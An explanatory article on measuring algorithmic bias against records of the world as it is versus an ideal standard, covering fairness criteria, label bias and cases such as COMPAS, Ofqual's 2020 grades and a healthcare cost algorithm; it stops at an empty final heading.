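# Measuring bias against the world as it should be rather than the world as it is

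## What does it mean to measure bias against a baseline?

In machine learning, bias usually means a systematic difference in how a system treats groups of people, such as women and men, that someone regards as a fault. To test for bias, a researcher compares the system's outputs with a standard, called the baseline, and looks for a departure from it. Most tests use an observed baseline, which comes from records of the world as it is, such as which borrowers repaid, which defendants committed another crime, or which applicants an employer hired. An ideal baseline comes from a description of the world as it should be, such as one in which no lender had ever refused a customer because of race. Whether a system counts as biased can depend on which baseline the researcher uses.

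### A bank and its classifier

A bank might use a classifier to decide on loan applications. A classifier is a model that assigns people or things to categories, in this case "approve" and "refuse". It learns from past cases, each of which pairs features, such as income and credit history, with a label. The label is the recorded answer that the classifier learns to reproduce and is later tested against. The label is usually written Y, and the classifier's prediction Ŷ (read "Y-hat"). Here Y = 1 means the borrower repaid and Y = 0 means the borrower defaulted, while Ŷ = 1 means approve and Ŷ = 0 means refuse.

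The bank wants to know an applicant's ability to repay. That ability is the construct, which the label is supposed to record, and somebody has to decide what counts as a record of it. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, used 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. They counted a person as in default if the person failed to pay a debt on at least one account for at least 90 days within the following 18 to 24 months. A lender with different records might use its loan officers' past decisions as labels, and then Y = 1 would mean only that an officer had approved the applicant. The Gradient's *What does it really mean for an algorithm to be biased?* makes the general point with the SAT, the American college admissions test. An SAT score is a good measure of skill at taking the SAT, and bias becomes a question only when someone uses the score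 to measure something else, such as future performance in college.

The protected attribute, A, is the characteristic by which a test compares groups, such as sex or race. With two groups, A is 0 for one and 1 for the other. Deleting A from the data does not eliminate bias, because a model can often infer a person's group from other features, which Hardt and colleagues call redundant encoding. The tests therefore compare the model's results across groups.

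A group's base rate is the share of its members with the positive label, which here means the share who repay. A true positive is an approved applicant who repays, and a false positive is an approved applicant who defaults. The true positive rate is the share of all repayers that the classifier approves, and the false positive rate is the share of all defaulters that it approves. Both rates depend on the label, so computing them means treating the recorded outcomes as correct.

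### Three formulas for equal treatment

In the formulas below, P( … | … ) is the probability of what comes before the bar given what comes after it, so P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) is the probability that a member of group 0 is approved.

Demographic parity, or statistical parity, requires that

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1).

In words, the bank approves the same share of applicants in both groups. The label does not appear in the formula at all.

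Equalized odds, the criterion that Hardt and colleagues proposed, requires that

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and for y = 1.

The criterion requires that people who repay have the same chance of approval whichever group they belong to, and the same for people who default. This makes true positive rates (y = 1) and false positive rates (y = 0) equal across groups.

Calibration applies to scores. Many classifiers first compute a number R for each applicant and then approve everyone above some threshold. Calibration requires, for every score r, that

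P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = 0) = P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = 1).

Under this criterion, people with the same score repay equally often in every group. Some writers also require the score to equal the actual repayment rate, so that 70 percent of the people with a score of 0.7 repay.

These three criteria can conflict, and the conflict became famous through COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. In 2016, the news site ProPublica reported that the program wrongly flagged Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Yet Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended equally often. The program therefore did well on calibration but badly on equalized odds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* recounts that computer scientists soon proved that no imperfect predictor can satisfy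 both when base rates differ between groups.

A little algebra shows why, at least for a plain yes-or-no prediction. Write p for a group's base rate, TPR for its true positive rate and FPR for its false positive rate. Among approved applicants, the share who repay is

TPR × p / (TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)).

If both groups have the same TPR and FPR, as equalized odds requires, but p differs between them, then an approval is better evidence of repayment in one group than in the other. This gap closes only if FPR is zero, meaning that the classifier never approves a defaulter. By the same reasoning, a refusal is equally strong evidence of default in both groups only if the classifier never refuses a repayer, so only a perfect classifier avoids both gaps.

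The choice affects both applicants and lenders. Using the 2003 credit scores, Hardt and colleagues computed the best thresholds for a lender that breaks even when 82 percent of borrowers do not default. A single threshold for everyone kept 99.3 percent of the maximum profit, equalized odds kept 80.2 percent, and demographic parity kept 69.8 percent. Black applicants who would not have defaulted had a significantly harder time getting a loan than others under the single threshold, and an easier time under demographic parity.

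### Bias as a departure from a norm

Each formula defines bias as a failure to meet some condition. Thomas Kelly, a philosopher at Princeton, thinks that bias in general has this structure. The introduction to his book *Bias: A Philosophical Study* (2022; excerpted in Princeton Alumni Weekly) traces the word to the English game of lawn bowls. Makers weighted one side of each ball so that it would curve, and the "bias" was whatever pulled the ball off the straight path. People needed an idea of the straight path to say that the ball had a bias.

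Kelly's baseline is a norm rather than a path, and bias involves a "systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness". Public Discourse (2023) illustrates this with a criminal court, whose standard is to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. Failures caused by faulty evidence or honest misjudgment are only errors if they follow no pattern. But if they happen because the judge believes that defendants of a certain race are probably guilty, they are systematic, and the court is biased.

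A claim of bias is therefore incomplete until someone names the norm being departed from. In Kelly's example, a woman is convinced before a trial begins that the defendant did it. She is biased if she is the judge but not if she is a witness who saw the crime, because the two roles have different standards. Johnson (2024), in *Varieties of Bias*, adds that this explains why disputes over bias are so hard to settle, since people who disagree about which norms are genuine will each see the other as departing from one. For example, a lender may hold that a classifier should match repayment records, while a critic holds that it should approve equal shares of each group. If the groups repay at different rates, each will find the other's classifier biased. More data on what the classifiers do will not settle the dispute, because the lender and the critic may already agree about that.

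The account has counterexamples. Someone who always mispronounces a word, or always makes the same mistake in long division, departs systematically from a standard of correctness, but few people would call that bias. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of a basketball referee who is incompetent but favors neither team, because he consistently calls one kind of foul as another, equally often against both. Kelly answers that he aims to capture the theoretically important notion near the ordinary word, even if the two differ in marginal cases, rather than to list necessary and sufficient conditions.

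The counterexamples matter little for classifiers, because the usual measures are narrower than Kelly's definition and detect only departures that differ between groups. A bank whose software wrongly refuses a tenth of good applicants in every group resembles the referee, and it can satisfy equalized odds. Kelly connects many biases to a failure to treat like cases alike, which is closer to what the formulas measure. Munch and Steglich-Petersen (2025), in *Wrongful discrimination as biased discrimination*, go further and use his account to explain what all wrongful discrimination has in common.

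A more basic dispute is whether bias is always a fault. Kelly distinguishes a pejorative sense of the word, which implies criticism, from a non-pejorative one. Calling a judge biased criticizes the judge, but calling a coin biased means only that it departs from the even odds of a fair coin. Selim Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, objects that this distinction fails in Kelly's defense against counterexamples and in his reply to skepticism about the external world, the two places where Kelly needs it. Berker adds that we should be suspicious of the idea of a non-pejorative sense. Kelly replied in *In Defense of Bias* (2025), resisting the suggestion that every non-evaluative use of the word is a misuse.

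This disagreement is partly about a word, but it has practical consequences. An engineer who calls a model "biased" because its outputs differ from population statistics may only mean to describe the difference. If Berker is right, the engineer has either misused the word or made a criticism, and a criticism needs a norm that someone is prepared to defend. Even if Kelly is right, readers will often take the word as a criticism.

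Not everyone thinks a norm is needed to identify a bias. Johnson defends a functional account, on which a bias is whatever tips a system toward one conclusion when the evidence fits several. Human vision relies on the assumption that light comes from above, and without an assumption like this it could not settle on one reading of a shaded picture. Machine learning has long used "inductive bias" in this sense, for the assumptions that let a model generalize beyond its training data. But Johnson grants that the account needs a further theory to separate good biases from bad ones. Anyone who complains that a bank's classifier is biased is calling the bias bad, and that judgment requires a norm.

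### One algorithm, several standards

Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, start from a neutral sense of bias as deviation from a standard. On their account, each kind of standard (statistical, moral, legal and so on) has a corresponding kind of bias, so the same thing can be biased by one standard and unbiased by another.

In the American figures they cite, women made up 7.8 percent of aerospace engineers and 97 percent of speech and language pathologists. Both figures differ from women's share of the population, so both professions show a statistical bias. Whether either shows a moral bias depends on how jobs ought to be distributed and what produced the gap, neither of which we can determine from the percentages alone.

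Even a purely statistical standard involves choosing what to measure against. Danks and London imagine a self-driving car that learned only from Pittsburgh traffic. It may have no statistical bias relative to driving in Pittsburgh, but it is statistically biased relative to driving across the United States, where its makers intend to sell it.

The case that bears most directly on ideal baselines is an algorithm that will help allocate healthcare. Its decisions will change the future population, so if care is now distributed unjustly, an algorithm that accurately reproduces that distribution would help preserve the injustice. The developers might therefore train it on data that reflect the distribution they want rather than the one they observe. The algorithm would then deliberately depart from the statistical standard to meet the moral one. Danks and London conclude that calling an algorithm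 biased is "uninformative" unless one also says which norm it departs from and whether the departure is objectionable. This advice is not always followed. Birhane (2026), in the encyclopedia entry *Algorithmic Bias*, defines the term by a list that includes both "unjust" and "inaccurate" outcomes, though the healthcare case shows that an accurate outcome can be unjust.

### When the labels are the standard

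Hellström, Dignum and Bensch (2020), in *Bias in Machine Learning*, turn this kind of scrutiny on the formulas themselves. Most statistical measures of bias, they point out, use the labels as the correct answers. Their simplest example is the overall misclassification rate, which should be equal across groups:

P(Ŷ ≠ Y | A = 0) = P(Ŷ ≠ Y | A = 1).

This criterion requires the classifier to be wrong equally often in both groups, but "wrong" here only means "different from the label". Suppose the labels are a bank's past approvals, and its loan officers used to refuse women they would have approved if the women had been men. A classifier that reproduces all of those decisions has an error rate of zero for both women and men, so it meets the criterion. It also satisfies calibration and equalized odds, with a true positive rate of 1 and a false positive rate of 0 in each group.

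Hellström and colleagues argue that such a result means only that the model is as biased as the recorded world, not that it is free of bias. Judging the full extent of its bias requires a notion of the world as it should be.

For an exact copy of the labels this is plainly right. For an imperfect classifier, "no more and no less" needs some care. Suppose all of a classifier's errors about women are wrongful refusals and all its errors about men are wrongful approvals, in equal proportion. The misclassification rates match, yet the classifier is harsher on women than the records were. Equalized odds would catch this. And if a classifier does satisfy equalized odds, the gap in approval rates between the groups works out as

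(TPR − FPR) × (the gap in base rates).

A classifier that copies the labels perfectly has TPR − FPR = 1 and reproduces the whole gap in them. A less accurate classifier reproduces part of the gap. The test does not check whether the gap should have been there in either case.

Hardt and colleagues regard the same property as a merit. They favor equalized odds partly because it always allows the perfect predictor Ŷ = Y, which in their view "can hardly be considered discriminatory as it represents the actual outcome". The strength of this argument depends on what Y records. Their Y is default on a debt, which is an actual event, though an unequal society may have helped cause it. If Y is a loan officer's decision, the "actual outcome" may itself be discrimination. In their conclusions, they warn that the measurement of the target variable may be biased and call for scrutiny of it in each domain.

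Hellström and colleagues single out demographic parity as the exception because it has a built-in ideal, which is that the prediction should not depend on the protected attribute. This is only one ideal, and they do not recommend it everywhere. An employer might adopt it to correct a shortage of women among its programmers, but the researchers doubt anyone would want to equalize arrest rates for violent crime between men and women.

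Not every model needs an ideal baseline. Hellström and colleagues note that if an applicant wants software to predict whether a particular bank will accept an application, good predictions should reproduce the bank's prejudices. The same reasoning doesn't apply when the bank wants software to help it make the decision.

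## Why can a classifier trained on biased decisions pass a test for bias?

A test for bias needs correct answers to compare a classifier's predictions with. Developers usually get them by splitting one set of records in two, training the classifier on one part and testing it on the other. If the people who made the original decisions treated women unfairly, both parts contain the same unfairness. The classifier learns it from the first part, and its unfair predictions are then scored as correct because they match the decisions in the second.

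### The loan example in numbers

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to a bank for a loan, and 500 of each would repay it. The bank's officers approve all 500 men who would repay but only 300 of the 500 women who would. They refuse everyone who would default. The bank then uses these decisions as labels for who would repay, so the labels are correct for every man but wrong for 200 women.

The bank then trains a classifier on these labels. It approves 90 percent of the applicants whom the officers approved and 10 percent of those they refused, and both rates are the same for men and women. To do this, it must learn the officers' different treatment of men and women from applicants' sex or from features that correlate with it.

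| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Officers approved | 500 | 300 |
| Classifier approves, out of these | 450 | 270 |
| Officers refused | 500 | 700 |
| Classifier approves, out of these | 50 | 70 |
| Classifier's total approvals | 500 (50%) | 340 (34%) |

The classifier satisfies equalized odds when measured against the labels, with a true positive rate of 90 percent and a false positive rate of 10 percent in each group. Its overall error is also equal, because it disagrees with the officers about 100 men (50 + 50) and 100 women (30 + 70). An auditor with only the officers' decisions would find no bias on either measure.

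The result is very different if we measure against who would actually repay. The true positive rate for men stays at 90 percent because their labels were right. Of the 500 women who would repay, the officers approved 300, and the classifier approves 270 of those. If its errors depend only on the label, it also approves 10 percent, or 20, of the 200 women the officers wrongly refused. The true positive rate for women is therefore 290 out of 500, or 58 percent.

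The assumption about errors matters a little. Those 200 women may look much like the approved ones on paper, in which case more of the classifier's 70 "false" approvals would go to them. The true positive rate for women would be 54 percent if none of those approvals did and 68 percent if all of them did, still far below 90 percent.

The classifier would fail a test for equal precision, which is the share of approved applicants who have a positive label. Its precision is 90 percent for men (450 of 500) and 79 percent for women (270 of 340). An auditor who noticed this gap could easily misread it as a sign that the classifier's approvals of women are less reliable and that it should approve fewer women. A classifier that copied the labels perfectly wouldn't show even this gap, because it would pass every test of agreement with them.

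The bank also can't find the mistake by looking up who repaid, since the women it refused never had a loan to repay. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) describes a similar problem with bail. Courts want to know whether a defendant would commit a crime if released, but they see only what happens after the judge's actual decision. Corbett-Davies and Goel call errors in the recorded outcome "label bias" and consider it perhaps the most serious obstacle to fair machine learning.

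Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022), in *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*, give a formal definition. If Y* is the construct, here the ability to repay, then a label Y has label bias when

P(Y = Y* | A = 0) ≠ P(Y = Y* | A = 1).

In the loan example, the label matches the construct for 100 percent of men and 80 percent of women. Li and colleagues note that nobody can establish label bias from the data alone, because its definition depends on what the label is supposed to stand for.

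### A medical school that automated its selectors

In the 1980s, St George's Hospital Medical School in London used a computer program to decide which applicants to interview. *A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), an editorial in the British Medical Journal, describes how a staff member, Dr. Franglen, wrote the program to save work and make selection more consistent. He studied how the admissions staff chose candidates and adjusted the program until, by 1979, its scores had a 90 to 95 percent correlation with the selection panel's grades. By 1982, the program was doing all of the initial selection.

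The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. Women and applicants from racial minorities were less likely to get an interview, whatever their academic record. As many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin. Two senior lecturers, Aggrey Burke and Joe Collier, reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality in December 1986. Collier (2020) recalls in *A racist episode a necessary reminder* that the commission found the school "guilty of systematic racial discrimination" through its use of the program. Most of his colleagues ostracized him, and some told him he had brought the school into disrepute.

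The editorial stresses that the program only reproduced what the selectors were already doing and was not "introducing new bias". The case differs from the loan example because Franglen wrote the rules himself instead of having a classifier learn them from data, and because his correlation figure measured agreement with the panel rather than fairness between groups. But that figure had the same weakness as the bank's test, because copying the panel's prejudice brought the program closer to its target.

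A comparison with other medical schools would not have exposed the problem either. About 12 percent of students at St George's had non-European names, compared with 5 percent at Westminster Medical School, so St George's looked better than most. Lowry and Macpherson found this "more worrying than reassuring" because of what it might imply about the other schools. They also pointed out that the share of minority students means little unless it can be compared with the share among applicants, which nobody could calculate because the form did not record race.

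The discrimination became apparent under a different standard, under which sex and race should not affect an applicant's chance of an interview. That standard could not come from the selectors' past decisions, because those decisions violated it.

### England's 2020 exam grades

The English exam regulator, Ofqual, faced a related problem when the government canceled GCSE and A-level exams in 2020 because of the pandemic. Students take GCSEs at about 16 and A levels, which universities use for admissions, at about 18. Teachers estimated the grade each student would have earned and ranked the students in each subject. For most classes, an algorithm then set the spread of grades based largely on the school's past results in that subject, and assigned those grades in the order of the teachers' ranking.

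The algorithm lowered about 40 percent of the A-level grades that teachers had estimated, as Schools Week reported in *Exams 2020 no evidence poorer pupils disadvantaged concludes Ofqual* (2020). The public did not trust the results, and Ofqual told exam boards to issue new grades based on the teachers' estimates. That left three sets of grades to examine: the teachers' estimates, the algorithm's calculated grades and the final grades.

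Ofqual's *Student-level equalities analyses for GCSE and A level* (2020) asked whether the awarding process had "introduced bias" connected with students' protected characteristics, wording similar to the editorial's about St George's. Because the question was whether the process had introduced bias, the baseline was earlier years' results. According to Ofqual's announcement, *Summer 2020 outcomes did not systemically disadvantage students* (2020), the researchers broke down all three sets of grades by characteristics such as gender and ethnicity and compared them with results from 2018 and 2019. They found no systemic disadvantage by protected characteristic or socioeconomic status.

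The algorithm did especially well in this comparison. Schools Week reported that if its grades had stood, results "would have been more closely in line" with the relationships between student characteristics and grades in earlier years, although the changes under the final grades were small. This is to be expected, because the algorithm relied on past results and the test also compared grades with past results. If some groups did worse in 2018 and 2019 because they had worse schooling, grades that preserved the gap would pass the test.

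Ofqual's analysis is still useful for judging whether the 2020 process added a new disadvantage. Its *Annex Q* (2020) also addressed the charge that the algorithm had marked down poorer students in particular. The adjustments to teachers' grades were similar across socioeconomic groups, though they were larger for better-off students at the top two grades, A and A*, and larger for poorer students at lower grades. A later study, which Ofqual announced in *Grading gaps in summer 2020* (2021), concluded that students from poorer families had been treated fairly.

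The case is also less clear-cut than St George's. A selector's grade may reflect only the selector's prejudice, but an exam result records how a student performed, so a gap in exam results need not mean that anyone recorded something false. Group averages also cannot show whether the algorithm was fair to individuals, because an excellent student at a school with weak past results could lose a deserved grade even if every group's average stayed the same.

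### How much label bias overturns a finding?

In the loan example, the officers wrongly refused 40 percent of the women who would repay. Smaller errors can also make a test for bias unreliable. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, examined this using COMPAS, a risk-scoring program used by courts. Studies had found COMPAS calibrated by race, but they used rearrest as the label for reoffending. Police do not catch everyone who reoffends, and they may catch Black offenders more often than white ones.

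Fogliato and colleagues call people who reoffend without being caught "hidden recidivists". They write α for the share of white defendants who are hidden recidivists, and treat the records for Black defendants as accurate. They also assume that police never arrest an innocent person. They concede that these assumptions are implausible and adopt them to keep the mathematics simple. α can also represent how much larger the share of hidden recidivists is among white defendants than among Black defendants.

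The usual calibration test fits a statistical model that predicts rearrest from a defendant's score and race. The score passes if race adds no statistically significant information beyond the score. COMPAS passed when tested on recorded arrests. The researchers then checked whether it would still pass if some white defendants with no rearrest had in fact reoffended, considering every possible choice of those defendants. COMPAS could fail for some choices when α, the assumed rate of this hidden reoffending, was 0.04, and for all choices when α was about 0.07.

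A failure of this kind would mean bias against Black defendants. If more white defendants reoffend than the records show, white defendants reoffend more often than Black defendants with the same score, so the score overstates Black defendants' risk relative to white defendants' risk.

Another version of the test compares the two groups at each of the ten COMPAS score levels. In this version, 20 hidden recidivists were enough to overturn the finding if all of them were at level 8, where the recorded rates already differed most. When the researchers limited the hidden recidivists at each level to a tenth of the number of white defendants with a recorded rearrest there, the total needed rose to 30. These are worst cases, and it is unlikely that all 20 would share a score. The 7 percent result is more persuasive because it does not depend on who the hidden recidivists are.

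Label bias can also make a fair score look unfair. Fogliato and colleagues built a risk score from Pennsylvania sentencing records, and it appeared to overestimate the risk from white offenders. That apparent bias could disappear if α were only 0.03. In the version of the test that compares score levels, it would disappear if 1,001 of the 31,607 white offenders were hidden recidivists, meaning that 6.9 percent of the white offenders who reoffended escaped arrest. Adjusting the score to fit the arrest data might then introduce bias into a fair score.

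The same method can be applied to the older dispute about COMPAS's error rates. Setting α to 0.12 makes the true reoffense rates of Black and white defendants equal, but the gaps in error rates grow under most assumptions about who the hidden recidivists were. If many of them had low scores, for example, COMPAS had underestimated even more white reoffenders than the records showed. This is evidence against the common view that the two groups' error rates differed only because their rearrest rates did.

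Label bias on this scale is more likely for some crimes than for others. Fogliato and colleagues cite surveys in which white Americans were at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, though police arrested Black Americans for drug offenses more than twice as often. For violent crime, the limited evidence suggests that unequal policing is not a major factor. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that some developers therefore try to reduce label bias by predicting only arrests for violent offenses.

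### Diagnosed diabetes and actual diabetes

Nobody can count hidden recidivists directly, so Fogliato and colleagues could show only what would follow if there were any. In medicine, a better label is sometimes available. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) uses one to show label bias in predictions of diabetes, drawing on a more technical paper, an expanded version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023).

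Their data came from an American health survey that interviews people and tests their blood. The sample included 18,000 adults aged 18 to 70, surveyed from 2011 to 2018. The researchers trained a model to predict whether a doctor had ever diagnosed a person with diabetes, based on the person's age, body mass index, and race or ethnicity. They then compared its risk scores with a fuller label, which counted people as diabetic if they had a diagnosis or a blood test that indicated diabetes.

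The scores were too low for every group, but they were furthest off for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients, who had higher true rates of diabetes than white patients with the same score. Unequal access to healthcare probably explains part of this. For instance, among people with the same health-related attributes, Black patients tend to visit primary care doctors less often than white patients, which gives doctors fewer chances to diagnose diabetes.

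If doctors miss more cases of a disease in one group, a model that accurately predicts diagnoses will underestimate that group's risk of having the disease. An auditor who compared the model's scores with diagnoses could find them perfectly calibrated, because the cases doctors missed are also missing from the audit data.

As a result, some patients who would benefit from screening don't get it. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues use a risk threshold of 1.5 percent, above which a patient can expect to benefit from a diabetes test. A patient whose true risk is 2 percent but whose score is 1 percent would not be tested. Scores that are too low would lead to missed screening in every group, but most of all among racial and ethnic minorities.

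The model trained on diagnoses gave wrong scores even though its inputs included race and ethnicity. When the researchers trained on the fuller label instead, adding those inputs corrected the errors that a race-blind model made. A model can use race to learn that the same body mass index carries a different risk in different groups, but not to learn about cases that its labels leave out.

### Why more data can make things worse

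People often respond to a biased model by collecting more data. This helps if a group has too few examples, or if the errors in its labels are random and tend to cancel out. It doesn't help if the errors all go the same way, because another 10,000 decisions by the same loan officers would contain the same prejudice.

More data can even widen the real gap, by making the classifier a better copy of the officers. In the loan example, the officers approved 60 percent of the women who would repay and refused the other 40 percent. The classifier's true positive rate for women, measured by actual ability to repay, is therefore

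0.6 × TPR + 0.4 × FPR,

where TPR and FPR are its rates against the labels. For men it is simply TPR. Subtracting one from the other gives a gap of 0.4 × (TPR − FPR), which grows as the classifier gets more accurate.

| TPR and FPR against the labels, both groups | Men who would repay: approval rate | Women who would repay: approval rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% and 30% | 70% | 54% | 16 points |
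| 90% and 10% | 90% | 58% | 32 points |
| 100% and 0% | 100% | 60% | 40 points |

All three classifiers satisfy equalized odds against the labels. Women who would repay do slightly better under the more accurate classifiers, but men who would repay gain far more.

Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in experiments with active learning, a method in which an algorithm chooses which examples people should label next. One experiment used American census data from 1994, in which about a third of men but only a tenth of women earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers supposed that someone was using high income as a proxy for something else, such as skills or contribution to the economy. To simulate what income stood in for, they changed randomly chosen women's labels from low to high until the same share of women as men had the high label. They trained models on the original labels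 and tested them against both the original and the changed labels.

The experiment started with the labels of five women and five men and added one label at a time, up to 200. One method, fair active learning, chooses examples partly to reduce the gap between groups. It seemed to work when the model was tested against the original labels. The model was more accurate for women than for men, and the difference shrank as labels were added. But the model was less accurate for women when tested against the simulated construct, and that difference grew.

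The reversal probably arises because only a tenth of women had a high-income label. A model that predicted "low" for nearly every woman would therefore usually match the records, but it would be wrong much more often if a third of women deserved that label.

This can misdirect methods meant to help whichever group is worse off. Some of them collect more examples from the group with the lower accuracy. In the income experiment, they would have treated men as the disadvantaged group. The original labels were also a poor guide for choosing between methods. Of the five that Li and colleagues compared, the one that looked fairest against those labels was the least fair against the construct.

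A second experiment used real labels for 1,471 Twitter posts, each rated as offensive or not by about ten people. For each post, the researchers trained on the rating from whichever of its raters had the largest gap in accuracy between posts in African American English and other posts. They tested against an earlier set of labels, whose raters had been told to consider context rather than particular words. As the researchers added data, the gap in the classifier's accuracy between the two kinds of posts closed when measured against the biased ratings but widened when measured against the earlier, better labels.

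Li and colleagues chose conditions that would make the problem visible. They used an invented construct in the first experiment and picked the most biased raters for the second. The experiments therefore show that more data can make bias worse while a test indicates improvement, but they don't measure how often this happens. The better ratings may also contain some bias, so the true gap could be larger than the measured one.

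Adding features to each record carries a similar risk. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, show that extra features can make predictions worse when the label is only a proxy for the true outcome. They advise leaving out a feature if, given the other features, it correlates with the proxy and the true outcome in opposite directions. Suppose women repaid loans slightly more often than men with similar finances, but officers approved them less often. A model trained on approvals would count being a woman against an applicant, when it should count slightly in her favor.

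A classifier can also influence the data that developers later use to retrain it. Corbett-Davies and Goel give the example of police who patrol where an algorithm predicts crime. Officers record more crime where they patrol, so the new records can seem to confirm the old predictions. The bank has a version of this problem even if it switches its label from its officers' decisions to repayment, because it won't learn whether the women its classifier refuses would have repaid.

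## Is the fault in the records or in the world they record?

In the loan example, the bank's records were wrong because its officers had refused 200 women who would have repaid. Suppose instead that the officers judge everyone correctly. Again 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 500 of the men but only 300 of the women would repay. Employers have underpaid these women for years because of their sex, so the women have less money to cover a loan. The officers approve the 800 people who would repay and refuse everyone else.

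A classifier with the same error rates as before would again approve 500 men and 340 women. This time, if the bank lent to all 2,000 applicants and waited to see who repaid, the results would match its labels, and the classifier's true positive rate would be 90 percent for both sexes.

An auditor can find a fault only by comparing the classifier with a world in which employers had paid women fairly. Suppose 500 women would repay in that world, made up of the 300 who would repay now and 200 others. If the classifier approves 270 of the 300 and 10 percent of the 200, it approves 290 of the 500, or 58 percent. The figure at the prejudiced bank was the same, but the two cases call for different responses. The women whom prejudiced officers refused could have repaid a loan, whereas these 200 would default if they borrowed today, which would hurt them as well as the bank.

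### Two meanings of "biased data"

People call the data "biased" in both examples, but Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2020) distinguish statistical bias from societal bias in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*. Statistical bias is a systematic mismatch between the data and the world as it is, which can come from an unrepresentative sample or from measurement errors. Label bias is one form of it. Statistical bias also arises when a credit history counts only loans from formal banks, which understates the reliability of immigrants who borrowed and repaid informally. Societal bias can remain even when the data are representative and accurate, because they may still record "objectionable social structures".

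*Fairness in Information Access Systems* (Ekstrand, Das and colleagues, 2022) illustrates societal bias with redlining, the American housing policies that kept Black families from buying homes in wealthier neighborhoods. An entirely accurate survey of family wealth would show a large racial gap, partly because Black families had less chance to build wealth by owning a home. A lender that used the survey would have correct figures about an unjust situation. If the survey also misreported where people lived, it would have statistical bias as well.

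Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, use the term "historical bias" for much the same thing. It can arise "even if data is perfectly measured and sampled", because a model that accurately reflects past or present conditions can still harm people. Their example is word embeddings, which are lists of numbers, learned from large collections of text, that represent the meanings of words. Embeddings tend to associate "nurse" with women and "engineer" with men, and those trained on one decade's writing reflect that decade's stereotypes.

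This definition depends on both what the data contain and what the model does. An economist who wants to measure the pay gap between men and women needs data that show it in full. The same data become a problem when a bank uses them to decide who gets a loan.

The remedy depends on whether the fault is in the records or in the world. Suresh and Guttag point out that collecting more data in the same way will probably fix neither measurement error nor historical bias. More careful labeling can reduce measurement error, but it cannot change a fact that was recorded accurately. For historical bias, they suggest deliberately over- or undersampling some cases, so that the training data no longer match the world. Mitchell and colleagues warn that societal bias may have no technical solution.

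Sometimes the law removes an accurate fact from the record. American credit reports drop a bankruptcy after seven or ten years, depending on its type. Mitchell and colleagues note that rules like this have less to do with accuracy than with how a person ought to be evaluated.

### Health costs as a record of health needs

The best-known case of label bias comes from American healthcare. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial algorithm that helps hospitals choose patients for "high-risk care management" programs. These programs give people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more primary care appointments. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

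The algorithm was meant to measure patients' need for care, but it predicted their medical costs for the next year, using one year of insurance claims and excluding race. Patients at or above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for consideration by the program, and doctors reviewed others above the 55th.

The researchers had scores, costs and medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large academic hospital, so they could test the algorithm's calibration against both cost and health. The algorithm was well calibrated for cost. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 in the following year and white patients $4,995. But it was poorly calibrated for health, because Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients.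 Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were in worse health.

The two results fit together because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. The difference averaged $1,801 a year among patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, but poor patients may still lack transport or be unable to leave work or children. Distrust of the health system and doctors' prejudices can also reduce the care that Black patients receive. A model that predicts costs accurately will therefore underestimate Black patients' needs.

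To estimate how much this mattered, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the cutoff were equally healthy. Black patients' share of those who automatically qualified rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

They also trained three new models on the same hospital's data, changing only the label. "Avoidable costs" are those from emergency visits and hospital stays. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

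| Label | Share who were Black | Share of all patients' costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients. It made the model somewhat worse at finding expensive patients but better at finding sick ones.

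Doctors had the final say over enrollment, but they corrected little of the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black, compared with 18.3 percent in a simulation that chose at random among patients with similar scores. Enrolling the patients with the worst predicted health would have raised the figure to 29.2 percent.

The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients nationwide. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a label that combined health with cost, without changing the rest of the method. The excess fell by 84 percent, to 7,758.

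Whether the original label was biased depends on what it was for. If an insurer only wants to plan its budget, cost is what it needs to measure, and the cost records are accurate. The lower spending on Black patients would then be societal bias in a correct label. It became label bias because hospitals used cost as a proxy for need.

The new label also has societal bias, since injustice may have caused some of the illness it records. But an accurate record of illness directs help to the people whom injustice made sick, while an accurate record of loan repayment leads the bank to refuse the women whom employers underpaid.

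### Health care since the study

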